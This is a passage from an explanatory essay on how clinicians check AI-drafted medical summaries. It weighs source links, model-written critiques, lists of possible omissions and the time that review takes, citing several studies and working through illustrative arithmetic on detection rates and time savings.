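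Links to the source notes would help less with misinterpreted abbreviations, which doctors missed most often in the children's trial. A link from "multiple sclerosis" to a line containing "MS" appears to confirm the diagnosis. The reviewer has to read the surrounding notes to see that the writer meant mitral stenosis, a heart valve condition.

An omitted fact has no link, because the summary contains no statement to attach one to. A designer could instead highlight every source passage that has no link. In the clinic note, this would highlight the metformin, the penicillin reaction, the smoking and perhaps the temperature, and a doctor could check these at a glance. In a hospital record with 580 sentences, it might highlight several hundred, and someone would still have to decide which mattered.

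### Critiques written by a model

Another kind of aid is a critique, in which a language model describes possible flaws in a summary. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), training models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them.

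Those models are long obsolete, and much of the later work has concerned computer programs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find bugs in code. The model caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. So human reviewers can filter out some of such a model's false alarms, at least when they have the expertise to judge them.

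A critic can also look more reliable in a test than in daily use, where errors are rarer. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* includes a test set of 100 reports, half of them faulty, from two Chinese hospitals. If a critic flagged 80% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones, 89% of its warnings would be correct on such a set, but 30% would be correct in a hospital where 5% of reports were faulty. Doctors may start to dismiss all warnings if most turn out to be wrong.

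Critiques can cover omissions as well as false statements, but a critic with the same priorities as the summarizing model will tend to overlook the facts that model left out.

### Lists of possible omissions

In Bedi and colleagues' trial of CARE, their software that lists possible omissions, clinicians highlighted somewhat more omissions with the software's help, though the increase could be due to chance. In those reviews, the software correctly flagged a further 19% of the omissions that the clinicians did not highlight. A correct flag does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, although some clinicians may have agreed with a flag without marking the sentence themselves.

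Wrong suggestions also take up the reviewer's time. Going by the clinicians' review of OmitEHR, a doctor who read ten candidate omissions per patient would reject four or five.

A list could also make reviewers less careful with everything that isn't on it. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 50% of omissions. With a list, she finds 90% of the omissions on it but only 20% of the others, because she searches the chart less thoroughly. The overall result then depends on how complete the list is:

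| Share of omissions on the list | Omissions found with the list | Omissions found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% | 50% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% | 50% |

The longer list raises the total detection rate and the shorter one lowers it, but even with the longer list, the doctor becomes much worse at finding what the software missed. To detect this problem, researchers would have to report separate detection rates for errors that an aid flags and errors that it doesn't. The same applies to critiques and links, which may draw attention to the statements in a summary and away from the rest of the source.

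### What review costs

AI drafts save much less time when the time spent checking them is included. Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues, in *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*, measured this at MadeAi, which sells software for summarizing medical research. They presented the results at ISPOR Europe 2026, a health economics conference. The software reduced the human effort of producing a first draft by 95.7%, but the total time, including a reviewer's validation, fell by only 47.8%.

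If both percentages refer to the same job, one that used to take an hour now takes about 31 minutes, including less than 3 for drafting. The reviewer's work takes the other 28 or 29 minutes, more than 90% of the total. A faster model could therefore save less than 3 more minutes, while an aid that halved the reviewing time would save about 14.

The drafts needed review, since 7.2% of their 180 sentences contained a critical inaccuracy and 8.9% had a critical omission. These errors mostly concerned subgroups of patients, safety findings and the interpretation of results. The researchers, who all work for the company, do not report in their abstract how many of the errors the reviewers caught. This makes the time saving hard to evaluate, because a less careful review would have made it look larger.

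Song and colleagues found that the median time physicians in Seoul spent per note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with an AI draft. Some of that saving may have come from familiarity, because the physicians always wrote their own notes first and so had already read every case. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 130 words in 32 seconds. That is enough for a short draft but leaves little time to compare it with the record.

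Yesil Science's *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (2026) reports that AI drafts of discharge summaries save barely three minutes per note, though it also reports a meaningful reduction in burnout. A doctor can read about 720 words in three minutes, but the patient notes in the PDSQI-9 study had a median length of 2,971 words, which would take about 12 minutes to read. Checking a draft against all the notes need not take longer than writing the summary by hand, which also requires reading them. But if the draft saves time mainly because the doctor no longer reads the notes, requiring her to read them all would eliminate most of the saving.

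Organisations can also overlook the time that checking takes when they give the job to someone else. For example, the time saving the Home Office reported from its pilot did not include the time specialists had spent reading every summary beforehand.
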